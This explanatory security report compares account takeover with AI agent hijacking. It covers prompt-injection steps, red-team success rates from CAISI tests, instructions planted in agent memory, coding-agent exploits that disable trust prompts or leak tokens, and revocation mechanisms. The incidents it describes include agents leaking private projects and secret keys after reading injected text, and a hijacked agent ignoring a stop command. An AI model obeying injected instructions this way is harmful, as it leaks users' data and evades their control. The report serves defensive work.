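These rates somewhat overstate how well each challenge works, because an attacker who skipped one to try another counts as stopped, and phishers skipped 45% of phone prompts. Together, Google's checks blocked more than 99.99% of the bots' attempts and 92% of the attacks that began with phishing, and this combined result avoids the problem. The checks also inconvenienced account owners. When Google showed challenges to a random sample of ordinary users on familiar devices, only 35% completed the phone prompt, although more than 97% of challenged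 users got into their accounts within a short time.

These attempts are eight years old, and attackers have had time to improve. Newer studies, such as the 2024 measurement of password resets by Wang and colleagues, examine what sites require instead of how often real attackers succeed, so they can't be used to update the success rates. The largest recent case, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, began with malicious software on employees' own computers. A login challenge does little to stop such an attack, because the attacker can work from a computer the service already trusts.

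Login challenges catch attackers who sign in from an unfamiliar place and lack something the owner has. In every phishing case in the Google data, the challenge followed a sign-in from a country that was new to the account. An attacker who steers the employee's assistant doesn't sign in, so there is no attacker login to challenge.

### Why a correct sign-in doesn't stop prompt injection

Attackers usually take over an agent through prompt injection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls the attack "agent hijacking" when the attacker hides instructions in data that the agent collects for its task.

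1. The attacker puts instructions into something the assistant is likely to read, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or the description of a tool.
2. The employee gives the assistant an ordinary job, for instance dealing with the morning's mail.
3. The software around the model combines its developer's instructions, the employee's request and the fetched material into one input.
4. The model reads the attacker's words along with the rest and treats them as part of the job.
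5. The assistant calls the mail host with its valid credential.

According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the weakness is in the third step, because current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and untrusted data in the same input. A developer can label the fetched material as untrusted, but the label is also only text, so it works only if the model follows it.

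The request in step 5 passes every authentication check because it does come from the assistant the employee approved. A stronger sign-in can even do harm if the mail host gives well-authenticated callers more freedom.

Safeguards inside the agent can fail too. Ganesan lists exploits from 2025 and 2026 in which branch names caused coding agents to leak tokens, and settings files in a project turned off the prompt asking whether the user trusts that project. The protective code ran inside the agent, so material the agent was examining could disable it.

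### How often tests succeed in hijacking agents

In January 2025, CAISI published an early government test of agent hijacking. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built at ETH Zurich, with tools for office work, travel, team chat and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data containing an attack that pushes it toward a harmful task. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the harmful task. CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that was then among the most resistant to hijacking.

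Known attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, which succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining office tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the victim's setup.

CAISI also found that the average success rate of attacks across five harmful tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. One of the tasks was to send a two-factor code to a stranger. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would nearly always have succeeded, so some combinations of task and attack must have failed almost every time.

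These tests used a model that is now outdated, and results from 2026 vary widely with the kind of work an agent does. Anthropic's measurements for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, appear below the older figures, as reported by VentureBeat.

| Agent | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, office tasks, known attacks | 1 | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, office tasks, new attacks | 1 | 81% |
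| Claude Opus 4.6, coding in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a visual interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a visual interface | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, visual interface with added safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |

The tests used different attacks and tasks, so differences between the two models' rows don't measure progress. Comparing the two Opus 4.6 rows is more useful. No attack succeeded when the model was coding in a restricted environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it was operating a visual interface. The Rotterdam assistant is more like the second case because it reads strangers' email and clicks through travel sites.

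Later models did better. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which attacks on coding agents that adapt to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent tries would have a 56% chance of at least one success. The true chance would probably be lower, because repeated attempts tend to fail together. For Mythos 5, released at the same time, Anthropic reported the best result any model had achieved on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The September commentary on Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 reports a further improvement in resistance to injected instructions. It adds that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at questioning claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. An attacker could exploit this by sending an email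 that says the employee has already agreed.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest, run by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successes differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse was rare.

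Other testers attack the software around the model. Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating unknown flaws, added coding agents at its Berlin event in 2026. According to Rashidi, an entry had to break through a security boundary during ordinary use, for example when the agent opened a web page or project that the contestant controlled. Getting the model to produce forbidden text didn't count. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three targets, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. These flaws can be fixed like other software bugs, unlike a model's tendency to follow instructions it reads.

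For someone who connects an assistant to a mailbox, the success rate of a single hijacking attempt matters less than the number of attempts an attacker can make. Sending 200 emails costs almost nothing, and the attacker can send the same emails to thousands of people. A hijacking rate below 1% is much better than 81%, but people would not accept that failure rate from a password check.

### One theft, done both ways

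Suppose a competitor wants the past year's invoices from the Rotterdam employee's mailbox.

In an account takeover, the competitor sends the employee a link to a fake sign-in page, collects the password and the texted code, and relays both to the mail host before the code expires. The host detects an unfamiliar device, perhaps in a new country. It may ask for more proof and will often notify the employee. If the competitor still gets in, they can search the mailbox, download the invoices, read anything else of interest, and set a rule that forwards future invoices to them.

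In an agent takeover, the competitor sends an email that looks like a query about a bill and contains instructions for the assistant. The next morning the employee asks the assistant to deal with the overnight mail. It searches for invoices, gathers twelve months of them and sends them in reply to the query. The mail host receives a search, some downloads and one outgoing email, all from an application that the employee approved. The competitor never connects to the employee's account. The employee's first information about the incident is the assistant's report that it answered a supplier's question.

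A thief who tries to hijack an employee's assistant by email may not know whether the employee has one, what it can open, or whether it needs approval before writing to a new address. The thief also can't look through the mailbox and change plans. In CAISI's 2025 test, attacks seldom succeeded at some tasks, including stealing large amounts of data, but succeeded at simpler tasks well over half the time. A password thief, however, has to fool a person, who may become suspicious. An assistant that ignores the email probably won't mention it, so the thief can try again with different wording.

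| | Account takeover | Agent takeover |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must obtain | A password, code, session cookie or token, or control of a recovery path | A way to put text in front of the agent |
| What the service sees | A sign-in or session, often from a new device or place | The usual agent, or the employee if the agent borrows their session |
| Which alarms fire | Login challenges, new-device notices, checks on location | None at sign-in; possibly limits on recipients, amounts or volume |
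| How the victim finds out | From a notice, a lockout or the damage | From the agent's log, the sent mail or the damage |
| Speed | The attacker has to get in and look around | Starts when the agent reads the text, then runs at machine speed |
| How many accounts it reaches | One, plus those that recover through it | Every account connected to the agent, and other people's agents that read the same text |
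| What survives a password change | Sessions left open, tokens issued to applications, forwarding rules, a changed recovery address | The agent's own tokens and keys, the text that steered it, anything planted in its memory |

Services find stolen accounts partly by looking for behavior that doesn't fit the owner. According to the OpenID Foundation, rate limits, anomaly detection and audit logs all depend on one credential belonging to one actor with consistent habits. An assistant that borrows an employee's credential breaks this assumption. To the mail host, the employee appears to read at normal speed in the afternoon and open 300 messages a minute at night. If the host starts treating this as normal, it will also be worse at detecting a human thief. A separate credential would let the host track the assistant's own habits, but the theft of the invoices could still look normal because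 they left in a reply, and the assistant routinely answers mail.

Victims also rely on the sign-in to notice that an account has been taken over. In a user study, *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) found that more than 90% of participants expect services to notify them of logins, because it makes them feel protected. Some of the 72 real notifications the researchers examined were malformed or gave poor advice on phishing. Taking over an agent triggers no such notification, because there is no new login to report. A notice that the agent has emailed twelve attachments to an address it has never used before would serve the same purpose, but someone has to decide which of an agent's thousands of actions should trigger one.

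A single agent can connect an employee's separate accounts. A thief with the mailbox password must still use it to reset the passwords for the calendar and the travel site one by one, while the assistant may already have access to all three. One malicious text can also reach many agents, and CAISI's contest revealed families of attacks that often worked on other models and other kinds of task.

The usual first response to a break-in is to change the password. If the assistant signs in with that password, the change helps by locking it out. But the employee, believing the problem was a thief, will probably give the assistant the new password, and the competitor's email will still be in the mailbox when the assistant opens it.

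### Instructions planted in an agent's memory

Many assistants keep notes between sessions, so that the employee doesn't have to keep explaining that they prefer trains to flights. The software adds some or all of these notes to the model's input when a new task starts. An attacker who can briefly steer the assistant can have it write a note that may be included in the input for later tasks.

Suppose the competitor's email gets the assistant to record that invoices should always be copied to a certain outside address "for accounting". Nothing is stolen that day, and the employee deletes the email a week later without having noticed anything odd. In November they ask the assistant to send an invoice to a customer, and a copy goes to the competitor. The instruction no longer appears to come from a stranger, because it is stored among the employee's own preferences.

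Unlike ordinary prompt injection, a malicious note planted in an assistant's memory may cause damage months later, so an investigator who reads only the messages the assistant handled on the day of the damage won't find the cause. The damage can also happen during a task that involves no outside text, which a cautious employer might have exempted from checks for that reason. Replacing the assistant's token, key or even underlying model doesn't remove the note if the operator keeps the same memory.

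Zhou and Zhang propose that material an agent reads may supply facts for its decisions but doesn't gain the power to authorize anything merely by being in the agent's input. To apply this principle to memory, the software would have to store each note's source along with its content. The assistant could then use a note drawn from a stranger's email to learn that the host's office has moved, but not to decide where to send invoices. An assistant that condenses a day's work into a few sentences loses these sources unless ordinary code keeps track of them outside the model.

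There is little evidence of memory planting in actual crimes. The OpenID Foundation lists persistent backdoors among the possible aims of a poisoned tool description, and it also criticizes memory features that carry sensitive data from one context into another. None of the five incidents that Ganesan examines involved planted memory. Attackers may not have needed it, since one-off instructions have worked well enough. But an attack whose cause sits in a list of preferences is also less likely to be recorded as an incident.

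For some coding agents, a close equivalent is a project's settings files, which the agent reads each time it opens the project. One of the exploits above used such a file to get past the trust prompt. Anyone who can change the file can influence every later session in the project, including colleagues' sessions.

### Real cases

The GitHub attack of 2025, in which a planted bug report got an agent to publish private projects, was an agent takeover. The Instagram thefts of 2026 were account takeovers, although an AI support tool sent out the reset links. Ganesan describes a 2026 incident, called Comment and Control, that resembles the GitHub attack but needed even less text. Many software teams have an AI agent automatically review each proposed code change. An attacker put instructions in the title of a proposed change, and several of these agents read it and revealed the projects' secret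 keys through the code-hosting site itself. The keys were available in the environment where the agents ran, although reviewing a change probably required none of them.

The 2025 theft of credentials from developers' machines combined the two kinds of takeover. Malicious software packages started the AI tools already installed there and had them search for passwords and keys. The attacker controlled each machine before using its agents, and then used the stolen credentials to access accounts in the usual way.

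On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The company published its own report of the theft on November 3, and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, Engineer A, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a doctored version of a developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer and his colleagues did.
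2. In September, a supposed project director approached a second engineer, B, on a job site. After interviews with people from a company that didn't exist, B downloaded a coding assignment onto his work computer. It contained malicious software that his security tools didn't detect.
3. On October 20, the attackers went through B's computer to an internal AI tool and used it to compromise the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer, C.
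4. On A's computer they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy containers, which are packaged programs, on Binance's systems.
5. On October 29, they logged on to C's computer, used A's stolen credentials to deploy a container and started a malicious script.

Within four minutes, five of Binance's internet-connected wallets sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to the attackers. Other currencies followed. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first, partly because Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking authorizations during the theft. About $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen or intercepted by the time of the report. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

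In the Binance hack, the AI tool got the attackers onto two more computers, and nine days later they emptied the wallets with stolen credentials and a script, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). This sequence doesn't support the article's opening claim that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, calls the use of the victim's own AI the only new element. He says the rest didn't require a model and consisted of a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

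Segal's assessment is better, but the tool still mattered. B's computer alone apparently didn't give the attackers access to the wallet systems, and they used the tool to reach the people who had that access. They might well have found another way, since they had already tricked Engineer A once and spent five months on the operation. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that someone using B's computer could do more with the tool than B's job required.

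The published accounts don't explain what the attackers did with the tool. If they typed requests into it as B, they had taken over B's account and used a powerful program that came with it. If they planted text that the tool passed to A and C, or that it acted on with its own authority, they had also taken over the agent. Limiting what B could ask for would help in the first case, while the second would also require checks on what the tool did with material from B. The theft shows that an internal AI tool can connect one employee's computer to another's, but it isn't evidence about how often prompt injection succeeds.

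Segal also points out that an employee who suspects a job interview infected their computer has to admit to job hunting to report it, which may keep the company from finding out. He doesn't claim this happened at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. An employee whose assistant has leaked invoices has less to hide, unless company rules forbade the assistant, which they may well have.

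### Is this the old "confused deputy" problem?

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. In the original example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. The folder also held the computer company's billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

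The assistant that emails the invoices fits this description. CAISI calls agent hijacking "the latest incarnation of an age-old computer security problem", and the OpenID Foundation uses the term "confused deputy" for agents that call one another without proper identity checks. The traditional remedy is to make the deputy use the requester's authority when it acts for the requester. The compiler would have failed harmlessly if it had opened the output file with the user's permissions.

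Much of this is right. Limits that travel with each request, such as the mandates and macaroons described earlier, apply the traditional remedy to agents. Rashidi cites a system that checks every tool call against fixed rules before it runs. With a strict policy, it cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, provided nobody compromised the checking system itself. It is also still safer to list what is allowed than what is forbidden. Another project Rashidi reviews tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had written for their agents, and got around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of trick.

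The remedy works less well when the attacker makes no request to the software. The compiler's user had known permissions, so the compiler could have checked whether that user was allowed to write to the billing file. The competitor who emails the employee has no account and no session with the assistant. The only requester the software can identify is the employee, who is allowed to send invoices to anyone.

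The assistant also can't ignore what outsiders write. A compiler never needs to follow instructions in the code it translates, but an assistant that handles mail is supposed to act on it. When the host in Rotterdam writes that the meeting will start an hour later, the employee wants the assistant to look for a later train. Zhou and Zhang describe the difficulty as allowing this kind of adaptation without letting outside text gain authority.

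Developers also can't fix the flaw permanently, as a programmer could fix the compiler in an afternoon. A model that resists one wording may follow another, as the jump from 11% to 81% showed, so developers can only make successful attacks rarer. Human deputies can be persuaded too, like the help-desk clerks who allegedly reset passwords for the Clorox attacker. But an attacker has to persuade each clerk separately, while a text that works on one copy of an assistant has a good chance of working on all of them.

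The old advice to put the check outside the deputy therefore remains the best available, but such a check cannot stop misuse that stays within what the employee has permitted. Suppose someone posing as the Rotterdam host writes from a similar address that the meeting has moved to Thursday. The assistant exchanges the ticket for a €184 one from the approved railway, within the price ceiling and before the mandate expires. The exchange passes every check, but the employee misses the meeting because it had not moved.

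## Revoking an agent's authority and restoring control

The employee who missed the Rotterdam meeting because the assistant acted on a false email will want to stop the assistant before another false email arrives. Canceling one credential is not enough, because an agent's authority is spread over several places.

### What has to end

| What is left | What happens if nobody ends it | Who can end it |
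|---|---|---|
| Access token | It works until it expires | The authorization server, if the service checks with it |
| Refresh token | The assistant keeps getting new access tokens | The authorization server |
| The agent's own key | The assistant can sign in again and ask for new tokens | Whoever registered the key |
| Sub-agents' authority | A fare-search agent carries on with its part of the job | Whoever issued or checks their credentials |
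| Queued actions | An email scheduled for the morning still goes out | The system that holds the queue |
| Copied data | Invoices stay on the operator's servers or in a stranger's mailbox | Only whoever has the copy |

The last three rows are easy to forget because they don't look like credentials. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan, and that a stored result can remain after permission to read its source has ended. Withdrawing an approval may mean that a queued message should not be sent. If the service's confirmation is lost, the agent can't tell whether the message was sent.

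South separates revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from de-provisioning, which removes its identity. After its tokens are revoked, an agent may still be on the identity provider's list of registered agents and on the access lists of many applications, and someone who controls its key could then regain access. South wants a company's identity provider to delete the agent's record, tell every connected application to do the same, and transfer or shut down whatever the agent owned.

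### Four ways to end a token

The simplest mechanism is to let the agent's credentials expire. A token that lasts five minutes does not need to be cancelled, and Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. This works only if something also stops the refresh token from being used to obtain new ones.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardizes the second mechanism, a revocation call. An application sends a token to the authorization server and asks it to cancel the token. Servers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens and "should" be able to cancel access tokens. When an application cancels a refresh token, a server that can cancel access tokens should also cancel those that came from the same approval.

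The application makes the revocation call, and the server refuses it unless the token belongs to that application. The standard is meant for cleaning up, for instance when someone uninstalls a program, and according to its text it isn't a defense against token theft. An agent that has been taken over can't be relied on to cancel its own access, so the employee needs a settings page at the authorization server, which is allowed under the standard but not described in it.

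The server also reports success when it receives a token it doesn't recognize, because a token that doesn't work needs no canceling. A success message therefore doesn't prove that the call canceled a working token.

The number of tokens that one revocation call ends depends on the product. According to Ping Identity's */oauth2/token/revoke* documentation, revoking a refresh token ends only the tokens from that one approval, and tokens from other approvals need separate calls. According to Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*, a single call to its server ends every token the application holds for that user. If an employee approved an agent's access to mail in March and to the calendar in May, one call could cut off both on Connect2id's server but only one of them on Ping Identity's.

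Whether a canceled access token stops working at once depends on its format. Some tokens are self-contained, so the mail host can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, and it will go on accepting the token after that server has canceled it. Other tokens are only reference numbers, and the mail host has to query the authorization server to find out what each one permits. This check, called introspection, is the third mechanism. It makes a cancellation take effect at the next request, but it adds an exchange each time and works only while the authorization server is up. If the host stores the answers for ten minutes to reduce traffic, it can go on accepting a canceled token for up to ten minutes.

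The fourth mechanism is a pushed signal. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending signed messages about security events between companies. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), usually called CAEP, defines the messages for one set of events. Its "session revoked" message can refer to one session or to every session that matches a description, such as all of one user's sessions on one laptop. A companion standard, RISC, covers incidents such as a disabled account or a compromised credential, according to a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference. All three became final in September 2025 after more than six years of work, according to *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025).

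With signals, the receiver doesn't have to check at every request, but it needs a prior arrangement with the sender. An employer can set one up with its calendar provider, but a public travel site will rarely have one with the employer. CAEP also wasn't designed around agents. Although Cappalli and Tulshibagwale mention "robotic users", none of CAEP's eight event types is specific to a withdrawn delegation, so an identity provider would have to report one as a revoked session or a changed token. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) lets a product comply without supporting every use case it lists, so two compliant products may still have few signals in common.

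Kasselman and colleagues want services to end sessions and discard stored tokens "without undue delay" after receiving a signal. South also mentions OpenID Provider Commands, an emerging protocol that lets an identity provider order a service to end a particular user's access instead of only notifying it.

### What a password change sets off

Changing the password locks out an assistant that signs in with it, but is much less certain to lock out one that has its own token.

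| Mechanism | Does a password change start it? |
|---|---|
| Expiry | No. The token runs out when it would have anyway |
| OAuth revocation call | No. The application has to make the call, although a server may choose to cancel its tokens |
| Introspection | Only if the authorization server has canceled the approval |
| Pushed signal | Yes, if the provider sends CAEP's "credential change" message |

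The "credential change" message explicitly covers password changes and resets, but it only reports the change and doesn't require the service that receives it to act. SGNL, a company that sells such systems, writes that each service defines its own policy for using the information. One calendar provider may end every session and revoke every token, while another may do nothing.

Websites vary just as much in what they do with their own sessions. Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, opened accounts on 111 of the most visited websites and changed the passwords. Of the 96 sites that let a signed-in user do this, 8 announced that the change ended all sessions and 12 that it ended some. Another 21 signed the researchers out of their current session without warning. Some sites may have ended other sessions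 without saying so, so the number that end all sessions could be higher than 8. The figures don't cover applications' tokens, and a person who has just changed a password has little reason to suspect that those tokens still work.

### How many actions get through

The delays can be added up. Suppose a hijacked agent takes r actions a minute. Let n be the minutes until someone notices and revokes its access, p the minutes until the revocation reaches the services, and l the minutes left on the agent's last access token. The number of actions it can take is at most

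E = r × (n + min(p, l))

The smaller of p and l applies because the agent loses access as soon as the service is notified of the revocation or the token expires.

If an employee notices a problem with an agent after 30 minutes and cancels its refresh token, but no service is notified, the agent can keep using its current access token until it expires. At ten actions a minute, an agent that renewed a 60-minute access token just before the cancellation has 90 minutes in total and can take 900 actions. With a 5-minute token, it has 35 minutes and can take 350.

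| Token life and signals | Noticed after 30 minutes | Noticed after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no signal | 900 | 650 |
| 5-minute token, no signal | 350 | 100 |
| Either token, signal arrives within 1 minute | 310 | 60 |

At ten actions a minute, shortening the token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes reduces the exposure by 550 actions. Nearly all the remaining exposure comes from the time it takes someone to notice a problem. If an employee checks the assistant's log once a day, the assistant could run for up to 24 hours and take 14,400 actions before anyone notices, and changing the token settings does little to reduce that.

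In *VERA*, their paper on revocation among agents, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) suggest a stricter budget for actions after revocation, r × (l + p), where r is the rate of actions, l is the token's full life and p is the delay before news of the revocation arrives. Adding l and p makes sense if the news has to reach the server that issues tokens, since that server could issue a new token just before the news arrives. At 10 actions a minute, with a 5-minute token and a 1-minute delay, the budget is 60 actions.

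South proposes limiting the number of actions instead of the time. If a mandate allows 50 actions, a hijacked agent can take at most 50, however late anyone notices. The limit has to apply to the whole mandate, because a limit on each token would reset at every renewal. It also has to be high enough for the job, and an assistant that sorts mail needs hundreds of actions a day, nearly all harmless. The theft of a year's invoices took only one outgoing email, so limiting the number of actions doesn't reliably limit the damage. Separate limits on the few actions that can do serious harm, such as writing to a new address, are more useful than one limit on everything.

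### Salesloft Drift

A single agent can hold tokens for hundreds of organizations. Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft, talks to visitors on business websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their own customer records, so Drift held an OAuth token for each of those customers. Google's threat researchers found that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from hundreds of organizations' Salesforce accounts, starting around August 8, 2025. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys.

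On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token that connected Drift to Salesforce. The tokens all belonged to one registered application, so the two companies could revoke them together without waiting for hundreds of customers to act. If each customer had pasted in a static key instead, someone would have had to find and delete each key. The revocation also stopped Drift from working with Salesforce for customers who had lost nothing.

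The revocation came about twelve days after the thefts began, and shorter-lived tokens would have made little difference as long as the thieves could renew them. It also covered only Salesforce. Google later found that the attackers had used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a small number of accounts, and advised customers to treat every credential connected to Drift as compromised. Revoking tokens could not undo the copying of records, so customers had to search the stolen data for passwords and keys and replace each one.

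This was token theft and not agent takeover, but for the companies that had to shut off access, the work was the same.

### Agents that several people share

Drift's tokens were easy to find because one company had issued them all. Agents that delegate to other agents are harder to cut off. Suppose an employee's assistant and a colleague's assistant both use their company's fare-search agent, which passes work to a booking agent run by an outside travel agency. If the employee withdraws the assistant's delegation to the fare-search agent, which agents should lose their authority?

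Liu and colleagues answer with a rule. Draw every delegation as an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the agent that receives it, and call the whole drawing G. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that one can get to by following arrows from a trusted starting point, such as an account holder. If someone withdraws the delegation e, the agents that should stop are

T = reach(G) \ reach(G − e)

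that is, the agents one could reach before and can't reach without e. In the example T is empty. The colleague's assistant still authorizes the fare agent, which still authorizes the booking agent.

Two common shortcuts can stop too many agents or too few. The first cancels everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation, which would stop the fare agent and the booking agent even though the colleague still needs them. The second cancels only the downstream agents within one's own company. If the colleague didn't use the fare agent, both agents should stop, but this shortcut would leave the travel agency's booking agent running because the company's system can't detect it.

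When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the software has to remove all of them before checking which agents it can still reach. If the employee and the colleague withdraw at the same moment and the software handles each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other delegation still stands, so it stops nothing. In Liu and colleagues' tests on random graphs, handling withdrawals one by one missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches.

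The researchers also ran 25 combinations of agent workflow and input, 20 times each, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. Canceling everything downstream gave the right answer 35.7% of the time, and canceling within one company 49.0%. Their own rule was right every time because it defines the right answer, so the useful result is how often the two shortcuts were wrong. Those error rates come from workflows that the researchers built for the purpose. To get a rough idea of real software, they extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 published applications and found that 31 contained a component with more than one parent, so sharing is probably common.

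VERA also lets a service check for itself which agents should stop. Companies sign each delegation and withdrawal, and each company signs a list of the delegations its agents have accepted, so nobody can hide a delegation that is still in force. For 2,000 agents, working out which should stop takes about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signatures takes about half a second.

The rule treats any one valid delegation as enough, so it doesn't fit an agent that needs approval from two people. It determines which agents should stop but relies on other systems to communicate this quickly. The fare agent must also lose the employee's permissions while keeping the colleague's. Liu and colleagues record the permission with each delegation, so a service can tell the two apart, but the service has to check.

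The rule is for an account holder who no longer wants to delegate. If an attacker has taken over the fare agent, the colleague's delegation is no reason to keep it running. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking a whole agent suits cases such as a stolen key. The person revoking access should therefore have to choose between "stop working for me", which cancels only that person's delegation, and "this agent is compromised", which revokes the whole agent.

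South considers revocation largely unsolved for tokens, such as macaroons, that agents can restrict and pass on without contacting the issuer. A travel site that issues such a token can still reject every token derived from it, because they all carry the same identifier. But an employee who wants to cut off a single sub-agent has to tell the site about a token it has never seen.

### Why stopping an agent should need less proof

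Every mechanism described so far starts with a request to revoke access, so the service has to decide how sure it must be of who is asking. In NIST's authentication guidelines, Temoshok and colleagues write that failing to invalidate a compromised authenticator usually does more harm than invalidating a sound one by mistake. They accept a single factor for reporting a loss or compromise, even on accounts that need two factors to sign in. There is a case for applying the same rule to requests to revoke an agent's access.

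1. A service that receives a request to stop an agent can make two mistakes. It can refuse a real request, and the misuse continues. Or it can obey a false one, and the agent's work is interrupted.
2. For a person's authenticator, refusing a real request is usually the worse mistake. This is NIST's judgment.
3. The difference is often larger for an agent. It can act hundreds of times while its account holder looks for a phone, and some of what it does, such as sending money, is hard to reverse. A wrongly stopped agent can usually resume, or the account holder can approve another.
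4. Authorizing an agent reverses the stakes. Obeying a false request gives a stranger's software access to the account, while refusing a real one costs the account holder a delay.
5. A service should demand more proof where obeying a false request does more harm. NIST's guidelines choose assurance levels on this principle.
6. So stopping an agent should need less proof than authorizing one.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two standards can be. Let q be the probability that a request is genuine, H the harm from refusing a genuine stop request and D the cost of a needless stop. Obeying is the better choice when qH is greater than (1 − q)D, which means

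q > D / (D + H)

If ignoring a genuine request to stop an agent would cost €1,000 in misuse, and obeying a false one would cost €50 in delay, the service should stop the agent when the request has more than about a 5% chance of being genuine. If approving a false authorization would cost €1,000 and refusing a genuine one would cost €50, the service should approve only when the authorization has more than about a 95% chance of being genuine. These sums are made up, but the two thresholds will be far apart whenever misuse costs much more than delay.

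Someone could cancel an agent maliciously. For example, a competitor could stop a rival's bidding agent an hour before the deadline. Lodderstedt and colleagues dismiss a similar threat because anyone who has guessed a token could do much more harm by using it than by canceling it. That argument doesn't apply here, because the proposal would let people cancel an agent with something less valuable than the token.

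D differs between agents, so the threshold does too. If stopping the payroll agent on payday does as much harm as letting a hijacked one run, the threshold rises to 50%, and one authentication factor may not be enough. An agent that watches for intruders is a clearer exception, because a burglar would want to turn it off. For most assistants, a service can keep D low by letting a request with weak proof of identity pause the agent but not delete it. The agent's tasks stay queued, the service notifies the account holder at an address the agent can't read, and work resumes after a proper sign-in. NIST's guidelines treat suspended authenticators similarly, allowing reactivation after the person signs in with a valid one.

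Someone could send false stop requests every hour until the account holder turns the feature off. The service can limit how many requests it accepts on weak proof and require a full sign-in after the second false one. NIST requires providers to judge whether an invalidation request is authentic according to the risk, so a service that accepts weaker proof must still require some.

Suppose the competitor has the employee's password but not the second factor. Under the proposal, the competitor can stop the assistant but can't approve another one, which is a good outcome. If stopping and approving required the same proof, the competitor could do both or the employee might be able to do neither.

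A competitor who can sign in fully is harder to handle. Such a person gains little by stopping the assistant but can undo the employee's stop, because reactivation requires only a valid sign-in. The two could then keep reversing each other's actions, as an owner and an intruder can with password resets. The low standard for stopping still helps the employee, who may have only one authentication factor left, or none. NIST lets providers accept a report of compromise after checking details they collected when they first verified the person's identity. To make the stop last, reactivation should wait a day or so and trigger notices outside the account, and in a company, an administrator should be able to block it. Premise 6 holds here only if the service makes it harder to restart a stopped agent than to start a new one on an account nobody has reported.

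A pause must also work without the agent's cooperation. A model that is already following someone else's instructions may ignore "stop" typed into the chat. The control has to be in the software that runs the agent, or with the services that accept its credentials. An agent that ignores a revocation would lose the protection that Zhang and Xu propose against a platform's refusal.

### The order of repair

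After an agent takeover, the order of the steps matters because an agent that still runs can undo them.

1. Stop it. Pause the agent and hold its queue, including anything it has scheduled or handed to sub-agents. Save a copy of its log and its memory, since the following steps destroy evidence.
2. Revoke. Cancel the refresh token, then the access tokens, the agent's key and its delegations. End the browser sessions it used. Replace every password or static key that it could read.
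3. Clear its memory. Delete the notes an attacker may have planted, and the email, document or settings file that steered the agent.
4. Undo its changes to recovery settings. Check the recovery address, phone number, forwarding rules, registered authenticators and connected applications at each account the agent could change.
5. Authorize afresh. Approve a new agent with a new key, after a strong sign-in, and with limits that would have prevented the incident.

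Pausing the agent comes before revoking its access because revocation takes time to reach every service, and a paused agent can't rush through its remaining actions. Revoking comes before repairs because an agent with a working token could change the forwarding rule back a minute later. Starting a new agent comes last because one that inherited the old memory or read the same email would soon follow the attacker's instructions again.

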